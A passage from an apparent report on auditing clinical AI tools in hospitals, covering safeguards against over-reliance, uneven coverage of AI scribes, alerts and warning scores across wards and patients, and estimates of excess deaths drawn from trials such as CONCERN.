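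Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. The group that answered before getting the AI's help lost confidence in its unaided answers sooner than it lost trust in the system. Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

Real tools rarely fail so completely within 40 cases, and in the last block the investigators had also mismatched the sound and the picture of the heartbeat. With 24 people in each group, the study does not prove that answering first is harmful, but it is a good reason not to rely on that step to protect patients from a faulty update. The hospital should watch for a fall in accuracy across many patients, because one clinician sees too few cases to notice it quickly.

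Recording an answer first may still be worthwhile because it gives the hospital the data it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR. It might also help staff maintain their unaided skills, although Schlicker and colleagues did not test this.

### When a safeguard loses more right answers than it saves

Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions. Their first answers are right 70% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and the two make errors independently. Without a safeguard, RAIR and RSR are both 60%. A warning makes clinicians more sceptical, which raises RSR to 80% but lowers RAIR to 50%.

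| First answers | Decisions | Right in the end without the warning | Right in the end with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 270 | 162 | 135 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 70 | 42 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **834** | **821** |

The warning prevents 14 errors of over-reliance but adds 27 of under-reliance, so clinicians give 13 fewer right answers. Yet they become better at telling good advice from bad, as shown by the sum of RAIR and RSR, which rises from 120% to 130%. In a trial that tested only wrong advice, the warning would look like a clear success because the added errors of under-reliance would not appear.

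The break-even point depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs:

**Break-even ratio** = cases where the clinician is first wrong and the AI right ÷ cases where the clinician is first right and the AI wrong

Here the ratio is 270 ÷ 70, or about 3.9, so the warning must raise RSR by at least 3.9 percentage points for each point it lowers RAIR. If RAIR fell by 10 points, RSR would have to rise from 60% to almost 99% to make up for it.

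In the dermatology study, the ratio was 171 ÷ 48, or about 3.6. A 10-point fall in RAIR would have cancelled out the benefit of even a safeguard that saved all 17 right answers lost to CORA's wrong advice.

The ratio rises with the tool's accuracy. If clinicians in the example stay 70% accurate, and the warning always adds 20 points to RSR and subtracts 10 from RAIR, the warning improves accuracy when the tool is right less than about 82% of the time. Above that, it reduces accuracy. If clinicians and the tool tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the warning needs a higher ratio of RSR gained to RAIR lost to break even. With 60 cases where both are wrong instead of 30, the ratio rises from 3.9 to 6.

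Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that the same arithmetic applies to a comparison with the AI alone. Clinicians add to the AI's accuracy only if they override it correctly more often than wrongly. In the example without the warning, they make 42 correct overrides and 108 wrong ones, so they get 834 answers right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also caution that a safeguard can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often.

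Despite the lower total, the warning in the example would still be worthwhile if each error it prevented were at least twice as harmful as each one it caused. This could be true of a check on high-dose chemotherapy, but probably not of a check on every routine prescription.

A hospital can also limit a safeguard to the advice most likely to be wrong. Suppose the tool marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and all 100 of its errors are among them. If the warning appears only on those 200 and has the same effect on RAIR and RSR, it saves 14 right answers and loses only three. If only half of the errors are marked, it saves seven and loses four or five. That benefit is small and would disappear if clinicians also found the marked cases harder than usual. A hospital should therefore check how accurate both its tool and its staff are on the marked cases before adding a warning.

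## Mapping which units, clinicians and patients get the tool

A safeguard against over-reliance protects only the patients whose clinicians see the tool's advice. To identify those patients, a hospital needs to count separately the people who have access to the tool, the people who use it, and the patients for whom someone acts on its advice, because a list of licences shows only who has access.

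### The three counts

A hospital can check who has access to a tool by looking at its licences and the settings that turn a score on for each unit. The software's log usually records whether the tool was used. Finding out whether clinicians acted on the advice takes more work, because someone has to match the advice to later orders and notes.

All three counts should start from the hospital's own list of eligible patients. A patient the tool never scored may not appear in its log, so an audit that starts from the log can miss the patients it is meant to find.

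The figures below are invented. They describe one month on three wards that all have the same LLM adviser, which gives advice only when a clinician opens it.

| Invented example | Surgical ward | Medical ward | Elderly-care ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with access | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Clinicians who used the tool at least once | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Eligible patients | 200 | 200 | 200 |
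| Patients for whom someone opened the tool | 150 (75%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Patients for whom someone acted on its advice | 30 (15%) | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) |

All three wards have equal access to the tool, and the same number of clinicians have tried it on the surgical ward as on the medical ward. But clinicians consult it for almost four times as many surgical patients as medical ones.

Clinicians on the medical and elderly-care wards act on the tool's advice for the same share of patients, 4%, but for different reasons. Those on the medical ward rarely open the tool, but when they do, they act on its advice for one patient in five, the same rate as the surgical team. On the elderly-care ward, nine clinicians open it for half the patients but act on its advice for only 8 of those 100 patients. They may be ignoring good advice, or the advice may be poorly suited to patients with several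 illnesses. The hospital would have to review cases to find out, as it would with overridden alerts.

Because some patients change wards during a stay, it is better to measure coverage in patient-days than in patients for a tool that runs continuously. If a woman spends two days on a ward with a risk score and three on a ward without one, her coverage is 40%. Counting her as covered would ignore the three days without the score.

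Coverage rates for small groups can also mislead. If a tool covers 10 of the 20 patients who needed an interpreter last month, that 50% rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The hospital may need to combine several months of data before comparing groups.

The work also grows with the number of tools. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, hospitals with any AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes listed. A hospital that can't audit every tool could start with those where missing or wrong advice would do the most harm.

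### Differences between clinicians

AI scribes offer useful evidence on differences between clinicians, because many hospitals grant access to them person by person. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic health systems. They classed 1,809 (21%) as adopters, meaning anyone who had received access, whether or not they ever used the scribe. At four of the five sites, access depended on eligible physicians opting in.

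The share of clinicians with access ranged from 7.1% at Mass General Brigham to 63.6% at Yale New Haven. The overall share was 21%, but Mass General Brigham supplied 5,392 of the 8,581 clinicians, and at the other four sites combined, 45% had access. Some sites let anyone apply for access, while others restricted it by clinical workload or asked leaders to nominate people.

Access also varied by role. Among attending physicians (fully trained doctors), 24.7% had access, compared with 12.8% of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 5.5% of residents (doctors in training). Access varied less by specialty, from 24.3% in primary care to 19.4% in surgery. Some of the gap between roles may be due to differences between sites, because a site with many residents and few licences would lower the overall figure for residents.

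The groups with the least access appeared to save the most time. Access was associated with 13 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care for attending physicians, 28 fewer for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 94 fewer for residents. But only 37 residents had access, and those who opted in may have struggled most with their notes.

Of the 1,809 clinicians with access, 577 (32%) used the scribe in at least half of their visits and 780 used it less. Rotenstein and colleagues had no usage data for the other 452 because some vendors could not supply it. The true share of heavy users is therefore at least 32%, and would be 57% if all 452 were heavy users. A press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, describes the 32% as a share of "users", although some of the 1,809 may never have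 used the scribe.

Other health systems have offered scribes much more widely. The six-hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied gave physicians access in stages. Vanderbilt University Medical Center switched its scribe on for more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025 (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). Cleveland Clinic opened access in waves over four months, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which staff of the scribe's vendor co-wrote.

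| Health system | Clinicians offered the scribe | Used it at least once | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hospital network | 1,868 physicians | 56% within a month of access, nearly all within about 14 months | Average of 29 notes per physician per month |
| Vanderbilt | More than 2,400 | 1,223 (about half) after 11 weeks | 20.1% of all outpatient and emergency notes |
| Cleveland Clinic | 6,130 | 4,826 (79%) after more than a year | 70% of eligible encounters among established users |

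Counting everyone who has ever used a tool is not enough to measure how much it is used, because the count can only rise and still includes physicians who tried it once and gave up. In the six-hospital network, primary care physicians and other specialists took up the scribe at almost the same speed, but primary care physicians went on to produce 80 to 100 notes a month with it, while the others produced only 20 to 25. Some of that gap will reflect how many outpatient visits each group has.

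The fourteen-month figure also depends on the physicians who got access first. The data end in November 2025, so only those with access by about September 2024 could have been followed for that long. Later groups may have been slower.

These studies can't show that a staggered rollout leads to wider use than a simultaneous one. Vanderbilt's figures stop after eleven weeks, and its clinicians included residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. About half had tried the scribe by then, close to the 56% of physicians in the six-hospital network who tried it within a month.

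The percentages in the table's last column need the most care because their denominators differ. Vanderbilt's 20.1% covers every eligible note, including those by clinicians who never used the scribe. Cleveland Clinic's 70% covers only clinicians who had used it at least 50 times, which excludes most who tried it and stopped. If half of a hospital's clinicians used a scribe for 70% of their visits, the other half never used one, and all saw the same number of patients, the hospital could truthfully report either 70%, the rate among users, or 35%, the chance that a patient's visit would involve a scribe.

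An average can also hide how use is spread among clinicians. Trade publication Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribe Physician Adoption Uneven, as Use Cases Evolve* summarises a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which found that organisations often have a group of heavy users, a group that uses the scribe for some visits, and a group that uses it rarely or never. An audit should show how many clinicians fall into each group. A ward at 40% use needs different help depending on whether everyone uses the tool for some patients or a few people use it for all of theirs.

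### Differences between patients

Even clinicians who use a tool often don't use it for every patient. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where 100 attending physicians could decide visit by visit whether to use a scribe. They used it in 18.2% of visits. The published counts give the following shares:

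| Group of visits | Share with the scribe |
|---|---|
| Patients seen by video | 40% |
| Walking patients treated in chairs | 25% |
| Triage and lobby | 10% |
| Main emergency beds | 10% |
| Second-highest urgency level | 11% |
| Three lower urgency levels | 19% |
| Arrived by ambulance | 9% |
| Arrived on their own | 19% |

Clinicians were less likely to use the scribe for sicker patients. The analysis left out the resuscitation area, so it provides little evidence about the sickest. When a visit goes without the scribe, the main loss may be the doctor's time. But if clinicians used a diagnostic adviser in the same pattern, its advice would be less likely to inform the care of sicker patients, who have the most at stake.

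Stanford physicians used the scribe in 16.9% of visits that needed an interpreter and 18.5% of those that did not, a gap that could be due to chance. Other hospitals should still check for differences by language, because clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported lost context and heavy editing, among other problems, in visits not conducted in English. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate scribes, notes that most published evaluations have looked mainly at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. The ambulatory study also recommends recording when patients refuse the scribe and why. Without that record, auditors would mistake patients' refusals for clinicians' decisions not to use it.

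Race and sex have received more attention in research on alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,849,606 alerts from 258,254 patients' primary-care visits at a New York City health system. The 512 clinicians in the study saw six or seven alerts per visit. They acted on 14.65% of them, which meant doing something substantive, such as placing an order or recording a diagnosis, rather than only acknowledging or postponing the alert.

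These alerts were conventional, not AI predictions, and date from July 2018 to June 2019 and July 2021 to June 2022. The study is therefore more useful for learning how to run an audit than for predicting what an audit of a current AI tool would find.

In a simple comparison, clinicians acted slightly less often on alerts for Black patients than for White patients, and more often on those for Asian and Hispanic patients. These differences could have arisen because the alerts differed between groups. When Viswanadham and colleagues compared responses to the same alert and accounted for similarities among each clinician's responses, they found no statistically significant link between a patient's race and whether clinicians acted. The type of visit mattered more. Clinicians were also about 22% less likely to act in the later period than in the earlier one.

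The mix of alerts differed by patients' race and sex. Relative to preventive-care alerts, and after adjustment for age, illness and type of visit, Black patients received medication alerts at 0.45 times the rate of White patients and chronic-disease alerts at 1.31 times the rate. Asian patients received screening alerts at 1.63 times the rate of White patients, and women received screening alerts at 12.1 times the rate of men.

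Each of these ratios compares one kind of alert with another, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose White patients receive 20 medication alerts for every 100 preventive-care alerts. A ratio of 0.45 means that similar Black patients receive 9 for every 100. They could be getting fewer medication alerts, more preventive-care alerts, or both.

### When different exposure is unfair

Groups with different needs should receive different alerts. Women probably get far more screening alerts because some programmes, such as cervical screening, are meant for them. Patients who have had a vaccine do not need a reminder about it, and patients without diabetes do not need blood sugar alerts.

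The difference becomes unfair when two groups have the same need but the software detects it less often in one. Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups have the same need for a medication check. The alert appears for 200 patients in the first group and 100 in the second. Clinicians act on 15% of alerts in both groups, so 30 patients in the first group get the check but only 15 in the second.

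An audit of action rates would miss patients who needed the alert but didn't receive it. To find them, reviewers could sample patients from each group, decide from their records who needed the alert, and then count how many of those patients received it. Reviewers should decide who needed the alert without seeing whether it appeared.

In the New York study, alerts about social needs, such as housing or food, were less common relative to preventive-care alerts for patients from more socially vulnerable areas, where one would expect more need. The study did not measure each patient's need, so it can't establish that the alerts missed people, but a hospital that finds the same pattern should review some cases.

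Other results from the study are too unstable to use. Viswanadham and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the link between race and action on alerts was explained by the type of alert. For alerts about social needs, the model gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 × 10²⁸, which is too large to be a real effect. Such a result usually means that the model had too few cases in some groups, and the investigators warn of instability. They also found a small direct difference by sex, with about 6% less action on alerts for women, and advise caution about that result too.

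The action data also lacked details of how more than 60% of alerts were resolved, so it was not always clear whether a clinician or the software had closed them. Before the tool goes live, a hospital planning an audit should check that its system records how each alert is closed and whether a clinician or the software closed it.

### Why some units go without

In 2023, NHS England funded AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) documents how local conditions slowed adoption, drawing on interviews with staff and suppliers, observations of meetings, and planning documents. The first tools were due to come into use in December 2023. By November 2024, 24 trusts were using them, and by June 2025, 43 were.

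All 66 trusts had a share of the £21 million, so a lack of money to buy the AI does not explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because trusts stored and displayed scans on different systems, and engineers often had to connect the AI to each one separately. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection forms, and some approval committees met infrequently. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found this work easier, while others added it to the duties of busy clinical staff.

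Similar differences can also arise between departments within a hospital. Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* described missing connections between departments and a lack of standardised data within hospitals. A risk score can't run on a ward that records vital signs on paper, even if its staff want to use it.

Access can also differ within a unit because clinicians own different devices. Vanderbilt's scribe initially worked only on iPhones and iPads, and Wright and colleagues list owning an Android phone among the reasons that clinicians who were counted as having access had not tried it. An audit should count a licence as access only if its owner has a device that can run the tool.

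**Limited budgets** force hospitals to choose who gets a licence. Vanderbilt considered buying a limited number but decided that selecting the right people would be difficult, because many of its doctors see outpatients only part-time and trainees rotate between clinics. It bought a licence for everyone instead and recovered about 40% of the cost by cutting other scribe services. Where departments buy their own tools, enthusiasm may matter as much as money. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, which drew on interviews at European hospitals, found that purchases often depended on one motivated physician, who might lack the time or knowledge to see the process through. A department without such a physician may not get a tool.

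Hospitals may exclude some specialties because of the software's limits. Cleveland Clinic gave its AI scribe to complex specialties last, partly because the vendor was still improving it for them. In that final wave, 70% of eligible clinicians had used the scribe at least once, compared with 79% in the main wave.

Whether a tool covers a patient can also depend on the patient's route through the hospital. Ramsay and colleagues found that tools in the English programme differed in whether they covered referrals from family doctors, inpatients or emergency patients, which age groups they covered, and which staff could see the results. A tool limited to referrals from family doctors would skip an emergency patient's chest X-ray, even if it were identical to one the tool had analysed.

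A hospital has good reason to leave a tool off for patients in whom it hasn't been validated. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* tested a score that warns of deterioration in adults on general medical and surgical wards. It excluded patients who had been only in intensive care, the emergency department or the labour ward. If a hospital used the score in its labour ward, it would be relying on evidence from other kinds of patients, and normal changes in labour might set off false alarms.

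But leaving a unit out can exclude the patients at greatest risk. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 46% of sepsis protocol activations at one hospital came from outside the emergency department. The death rate was 24.8% for patients in intensive care, 13.5% for those on general wards and 10.4% for those in the emergency department. A sepsis tool confined to the emergency department would have missed almost half the cases, including those with the highest death rate.

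Whether an audit reveals gaps in coverage depends on how the hospital defines "eligible". If only emergency patients count as eligible for the sepsis tool, coverage could be 100%. If every patient who might develop sepsis counts, the tool covers little more than half of the cases. The hospital should report both figures and list each excluded group with the reason, so that readers can tell whether it chose to wait for better evidence or simply never got round to connecting a ward.

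## Estimating the difference in care between units with and without the tool

A hospital can learn whether patients in wards without a tool are worse off only by comparing them with similar patients treated with it. This is difficult because the wards that adopt first are rarely typical. A ward may get a tool early because it has compatible software, a project manager or an enthusiastic doctor, and it might have had fewer deaths even without the tool.

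### Why randomising wards gives the clearest answer

Assigning the tool to wards at random should spread such advantages fairly evenly between the two groups, so a later difference in deaths is probably due to the tool and what staff do with it. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, set out the assumptions behind this reasoning. One is that giving the tool to one ward does not affect patients on another, which is hard to guarantee within a single hospital.

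Weaker study designs can make a tool look more effective. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* summarises earlier research on computer alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Seven of ten non-randomised trials reported better patient outcomes, while the three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm.

The choice of comparison also matters for CHARTwatch, an AI warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The University of Toronto (2024) announced a 26% reduction in unexpected deaths after the general medicine ward introduced it. That figure compares the ward with its own past, when other things may also have been different. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) also used specialist medical units without the alerts as a comparison group. Kosmidis and colleagues report that this gave a risk ratio of 0.79, or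 21% fewer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.24, which is consistent with anything from half as many deaths to almost a quarter more.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports a similar change over time. The death rate among high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an AI warning system. These two percentages do not show how much of the fall would have happened without the software.

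### The CONCERN trial

The most informative trial of partial adoption tested CONCERN, the coloured score in this report's opening example. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues described the trial in a 2024 preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and Nature Medicine published it in April 2025.

Each hourly score draws on the previous 24 hours of records, especially signs that nurses are worried, and estimates the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of these signs. A nurse may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires a check every six, or may withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is close to 60 instead of the usual 90. Concerns expressed in nurses' written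 notes also contribute slightly to the score, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025).

Nurses, doctors and other prescribers see the coloured icon in the patient list when they log in. The icon does not interrupt their work, and they can double-click it to see the reasons for the score and how the score has changed.

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. Each system contributed a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A computer randomly assigned 37 of the 74 units to show the score and the other 37 to continue with usual care. The hospitals kept the same policies for responding to a deteriorating patient in both groups.

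Specialty wards, such as oncology, psychiatry and rehabilitation, did not take part. The trial also excluded children, patients who stayed 24 hours or less, and those receiving palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. This left 60,893 of 79,049 hospital encounters (a patient admitted twice counts as two encounters).

| Outcome | Units with the score | Units without the score | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
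|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrests | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |

A hazard ratio compares the risk of an event at any given moment among patients who are still in hospital. A ratio of 0.644 means the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score. NEJM Clinician puts the crude difference at one fewer death for every 250 patients. The increase in intensive-care transfers may partly explain the fall in deaths, since staff who recognise a decline sooner can move the patient sooner, but the trial did not test this separately.

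The preprint's reported 11.2% reduction in length of stay is wrong or at least mislabelled. Its adjusted ratio of 0.914 means that stays were 8.6% shorter, and the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours also differ by 8.6%. Summaries of the published version by Patient Safety Solutions and by Liu, in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, repeat the 11.2% beside a ratio of 0.91, so publication evidently did not resolve the mismatch. A hospital should use about 9%, or 15 hours, which also fits Columbia University Irving Medical Center's description of "more than half a day".

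Even 9% may be too high. By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group, and patients in intensive care often have long stays. The analysis of deaths adjusted for time in intensive care, but the analysis of length of stay did not.

### What the trial counted as a death, and where

Rossetti and colleagues planned to compare whole units, using data from the six months before the trial as a baseline. They dropped this analysis because so many patients moved between units. Without the earlier data, it is harder to check whether the two groups of units had similar death rates before the trial.

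In the analysis of deaths, a patient's group could change during the stay. Each death counted toward the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. If the woman in the opening example had died on her second day upstairs, her death would have counted against usual care. For length of stay, she would have belonged to whichever group had looked after her longer.

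This is a reasonable way to handle transfers, but a score can still affect a patient's outcome after she moves. If the yellow score led to treatment that saved her after she went upstairs, her survival would count toward the results of the ward without the score, and the measured benefit would be too small. If a false green score delayed her treatment and she died upstairs, her death would count toward that ward's results too.

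The "deaths" in the published table exclude patients who had another of the listed events first. In each group, the four kinds of event and the encounters listed as discharged alive (30,754 with the score and 25,521 without) add up exactly to the total, so each encounter is counted only once, under whichever event came first. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later counts as a transfer.

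Because the score led to more transfers, this rule could make the score look better at preventing deaths than it was. But the rule can't explain the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the group with the score would have had about 314 deaths instead of 181, and 447 transfers instead of 505. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the 133 fewer deaths. The reduction in all hospital deaths is uncertain, and could be well below 36% if later deaths were about equally common in both groups.

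Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could cause a similar problem. Some patients receive such an order during their stay, and a red score might prompt a doctor to discuss one with a dying patient. If the order came before any of the trial's outcomes, the patient would drop out of the analysis and the death would not count. An analysis that included these patients would show whether excluding them affected the result.

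### How many deaths the gap could represent

A hospital can use the trial to estimate how many more deaths to expect on wards without the score than if they had it:

**Excess deaths** = eligible encounters × death rate without the tool × (1 − hazard ratio)

If wards without the score have 5,000 eligible encounters a year, about 48 of these patients would die at the trial's usual-care rate of 0.95%. Multiplying by 1 − 0.644 gives about 17 excess deaths, with a range of 11 to 22 from the confidence interval. The formula is an approximation that works well when deaths are rare.

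The crude difference between 0.95% and 0.55% gives about 20 deaths instead. That figure doesn't adjust for differences in patients' age and illness or for the extra intensive care units in the usual-care group. It also includes the effect of shorter stays, which leave patients fewer days in which to die in hospital. The estimate of 17 is therefore better for planning, and it implies eight or nine excess deaths if the wards wait six months for the score.

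For the same 5,000 encounters, introducing the score would also lead to about nine more unplanned intensive-care transfers a year based on the crude rates, or 17 based on the hazard ratio. Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before introducing the score.

### When the estimate applies to another hospital

The death rate has to come from the hospital's own patients and be counted the same way as in the trial. If the rate for eligible patients is 0.5%, the estimate falls from 17 excess deaths to nine. Using the hospital's overall death rate would be a common mistake. If 3% of all patients die, many of them in palliative care, the formula would give 53 excess deaths, but the trial provides no evidence that the score prevents deaths in palliative care.

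The hospital's nurses must also record their work in much the same way as the nurses in the trial. CONCERN can detect an extra check only if someone enters it in the record, so it might produce too few warnings on a short-staffed ward where nurses record less. Rossetti and colleagues caution that nursing practice may differ in other countries, and that both health systems in the trial were urban. Running the score for a period without showing it to staff would show whether it still identifies the right patients at this hospital.

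Staff then have to respond as clinicians did in the trial, where the hospitals involved them early and prepared them with presentations, pocket cards and posters. A ward that switches on the icon without any of this, or that has no intensive-care bed available, may see less benefit.

The estimate also assumes that the score did not affect the units without it. Doctors who covered both kinds of unit may have become more alert everywhere, which would make the measured benefit too small. But if the extra transfers took beds that other units needed, the score would have widened the gap partly by making care worse in the units without it. Extending the score to every ward would then prevent fewer deaths than the formula predicts.

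The average may also hide differences between patients. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) analysed the same trial and found a hazard ratio of 0.419 (0.287 to 0.610) among patients whose primary language was not English, who made up about a fifth of encounters. They benefited significantly more than English speakers, so they may also lose more when their ward has to wait for the tool. Clinicians opened the detailed screen about equally often for different groups of patients, so how often they opened it does not explain the larger benefit, but staff could also see the colour without opening that screen.

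A hospital with a different tool needs a different ratio. Applying CHARTwatch's controlled estimate to the same 48 expected deaths gives about ten excess deaths on the wards without the tool. The confidence interval runs from 24 excess deaths to 11 fewer, so the hospital can't determine from this estimate whether those wards are at a disadvantage.

### Differences between clinicians who all have the tool

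Patients can also receive different care because one clinician follows a tool's advice and another does not. The best-known figures come from a Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The condition is treatable but often goes unnoticed. If the result was positive, the software prompted the clinician to consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction directly.

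The trial randomised care teams at 48 primary care practices to receive the software's results or not. *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) analyses only the 165 clinicians who received the results. The 41 "high adopters" diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the 124 "low adopters". Mayo Clinic's press release, *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, describes the high adopters as twice as likely to make the diagnosis. Mayo Clinic holds a patent on the technology and may profit from its use outside its own practices.

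Rushlow and colleagues defined adoption as ordering an echocardiogram after an alert. Because the echocardiogram is the test that makes the diagnosis, this definition alone could produce the difference in diagnoses, whatever the tool contributed to clinicians' judgement. Suppose each group has 100 flagged patients, half of whom have a low ejection fraction. If high adopters scan 68 at random and low adopters scan 34, they will find about 34 and 17 cases, almost exactly the published gap. The comparison therefore does not show that using the tool more doubles a clinician's diagnoses.

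High adopters were not chosen at random, and they also tended to have less complex patients. The reported odds ratio of 1.62 (1.21 to 2.17) is well below the 2.5 implied by the two percentages, presumably because it adjusts for some of these differences.

Some low adopters probably had good reasons not to order the scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, 2022) reports focus groups and interviews with 29 clinicians from the trial. One began to disregard the results after several were for patients with known heart disease. Another received a positive result for a patient with end-stage liver failure, and others said that cancer treatment could take priority. But some reasons had little to do with the patient, such as clinicians being unsure who should follow up when they received results for ECGs that somebody else had ordered.

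A hospital could estimate how many diagnoses low adopters miss by offering an echocardiogram to a random sample of the flagged patients they did not scan, excluding those already diagnosed. If few had a low ejection fraction, the low adopters would have been choosing well which patients to scan. The hospital could also randomly assign some clinicians to receive extra reminders, then compare the number of new diagnoses in the two groups.

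The same problem affects a more recent study of hospital wards, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, which followed 2,906 patients whom an AI tool had flagged as high-risk. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and the investigators classed the rest as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But staff had chosen whom to respond to, and a patient who had an arrest before anyone could respond might have ended up in the usual-care group. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a stronger test, a multicentre trial that randomises when the clinicians treating each group of patients get such a tool.

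### Tools that make no difference or do harm

If a tool doesn't improve care, patients on wards without it are no worse off. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) tested a warning that identified high-risk patients well. 10.4% of the patients it flagged died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But notifying a nurse about flagged patients didn't change how many went to intensive care or how many died.

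A newer trial, reported by Kosmidis and colleagues, had a similar result. It introduced an AI warning for septic shock at four children's emergency departments in random order, keeping the warning hidden at each department until its turn. The rate of early sepsis treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other. An audit of access during the rollout would have found a clear inequality between the departments, but patients' treatment barely differed.

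Comparing death rates may also miss differences that matter to patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between kidney alerts and lower mortality. The alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, but also with more dialysis. If a hospital used them on half its wards, patients on the wards with and without alerts might die at the same rate but receive quite different treatment.

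If a tool is harmful, the wards without it are better off. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites a 2021 trial in which kidney alerts were followed by higher death rates than usual care in non-teaching hospitals. This finding concerns only some of the trial's hospitals and may not apply elsewhere. If a tool had a hazard ratio of 1.2, the earlier formula would give about minus ten excess deaths a year for the wards without it, meaning that about ten more patients would die each year if those wards had the tool. Speeding up the rollout would then increase deaths.

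### When a tool narrows a gap

Care differs between clinicians even before a hospital buys any AI, and a tool can reduce those differences. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,604 colonoscopies at Wenzhou Central Hospital in China. Between June and October 2021, the hospital phased in software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the study compared the months before and after this period. The main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

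| Doctors | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 26.06% | 28.77% |
| Women | 30.05% | 31.45% |
| Gap | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |

The increase in adenoma detection with AI was statistically significant for male doctors but not for female doctors. The study included far fewer colonoscopies by women, so this doesn't show that AI helped men more. The gap between men and women narrowed by 1.3 points with AI, but the margin of error is 3.2 points by a rough calculation, so the narrowing could be due to chance. After adjustment for patient and doctor characteristics, women without AI still found adenomas more often than men with it.

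Other changes at the hospital could have contributed too. Zhang and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The extra adenomas were mostly very small, and the detection rate for advanced ones did not improve.

The software may also have widened the gap between experienced and inexperienced doctors. Experienced doctors found more adenomas with AI, but the detection rate among those with five years' experience or less fell from 25.65% to 24.36%, a change that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beginners, who are still concentrating on steering the instrument, may find the extra marks distracting.

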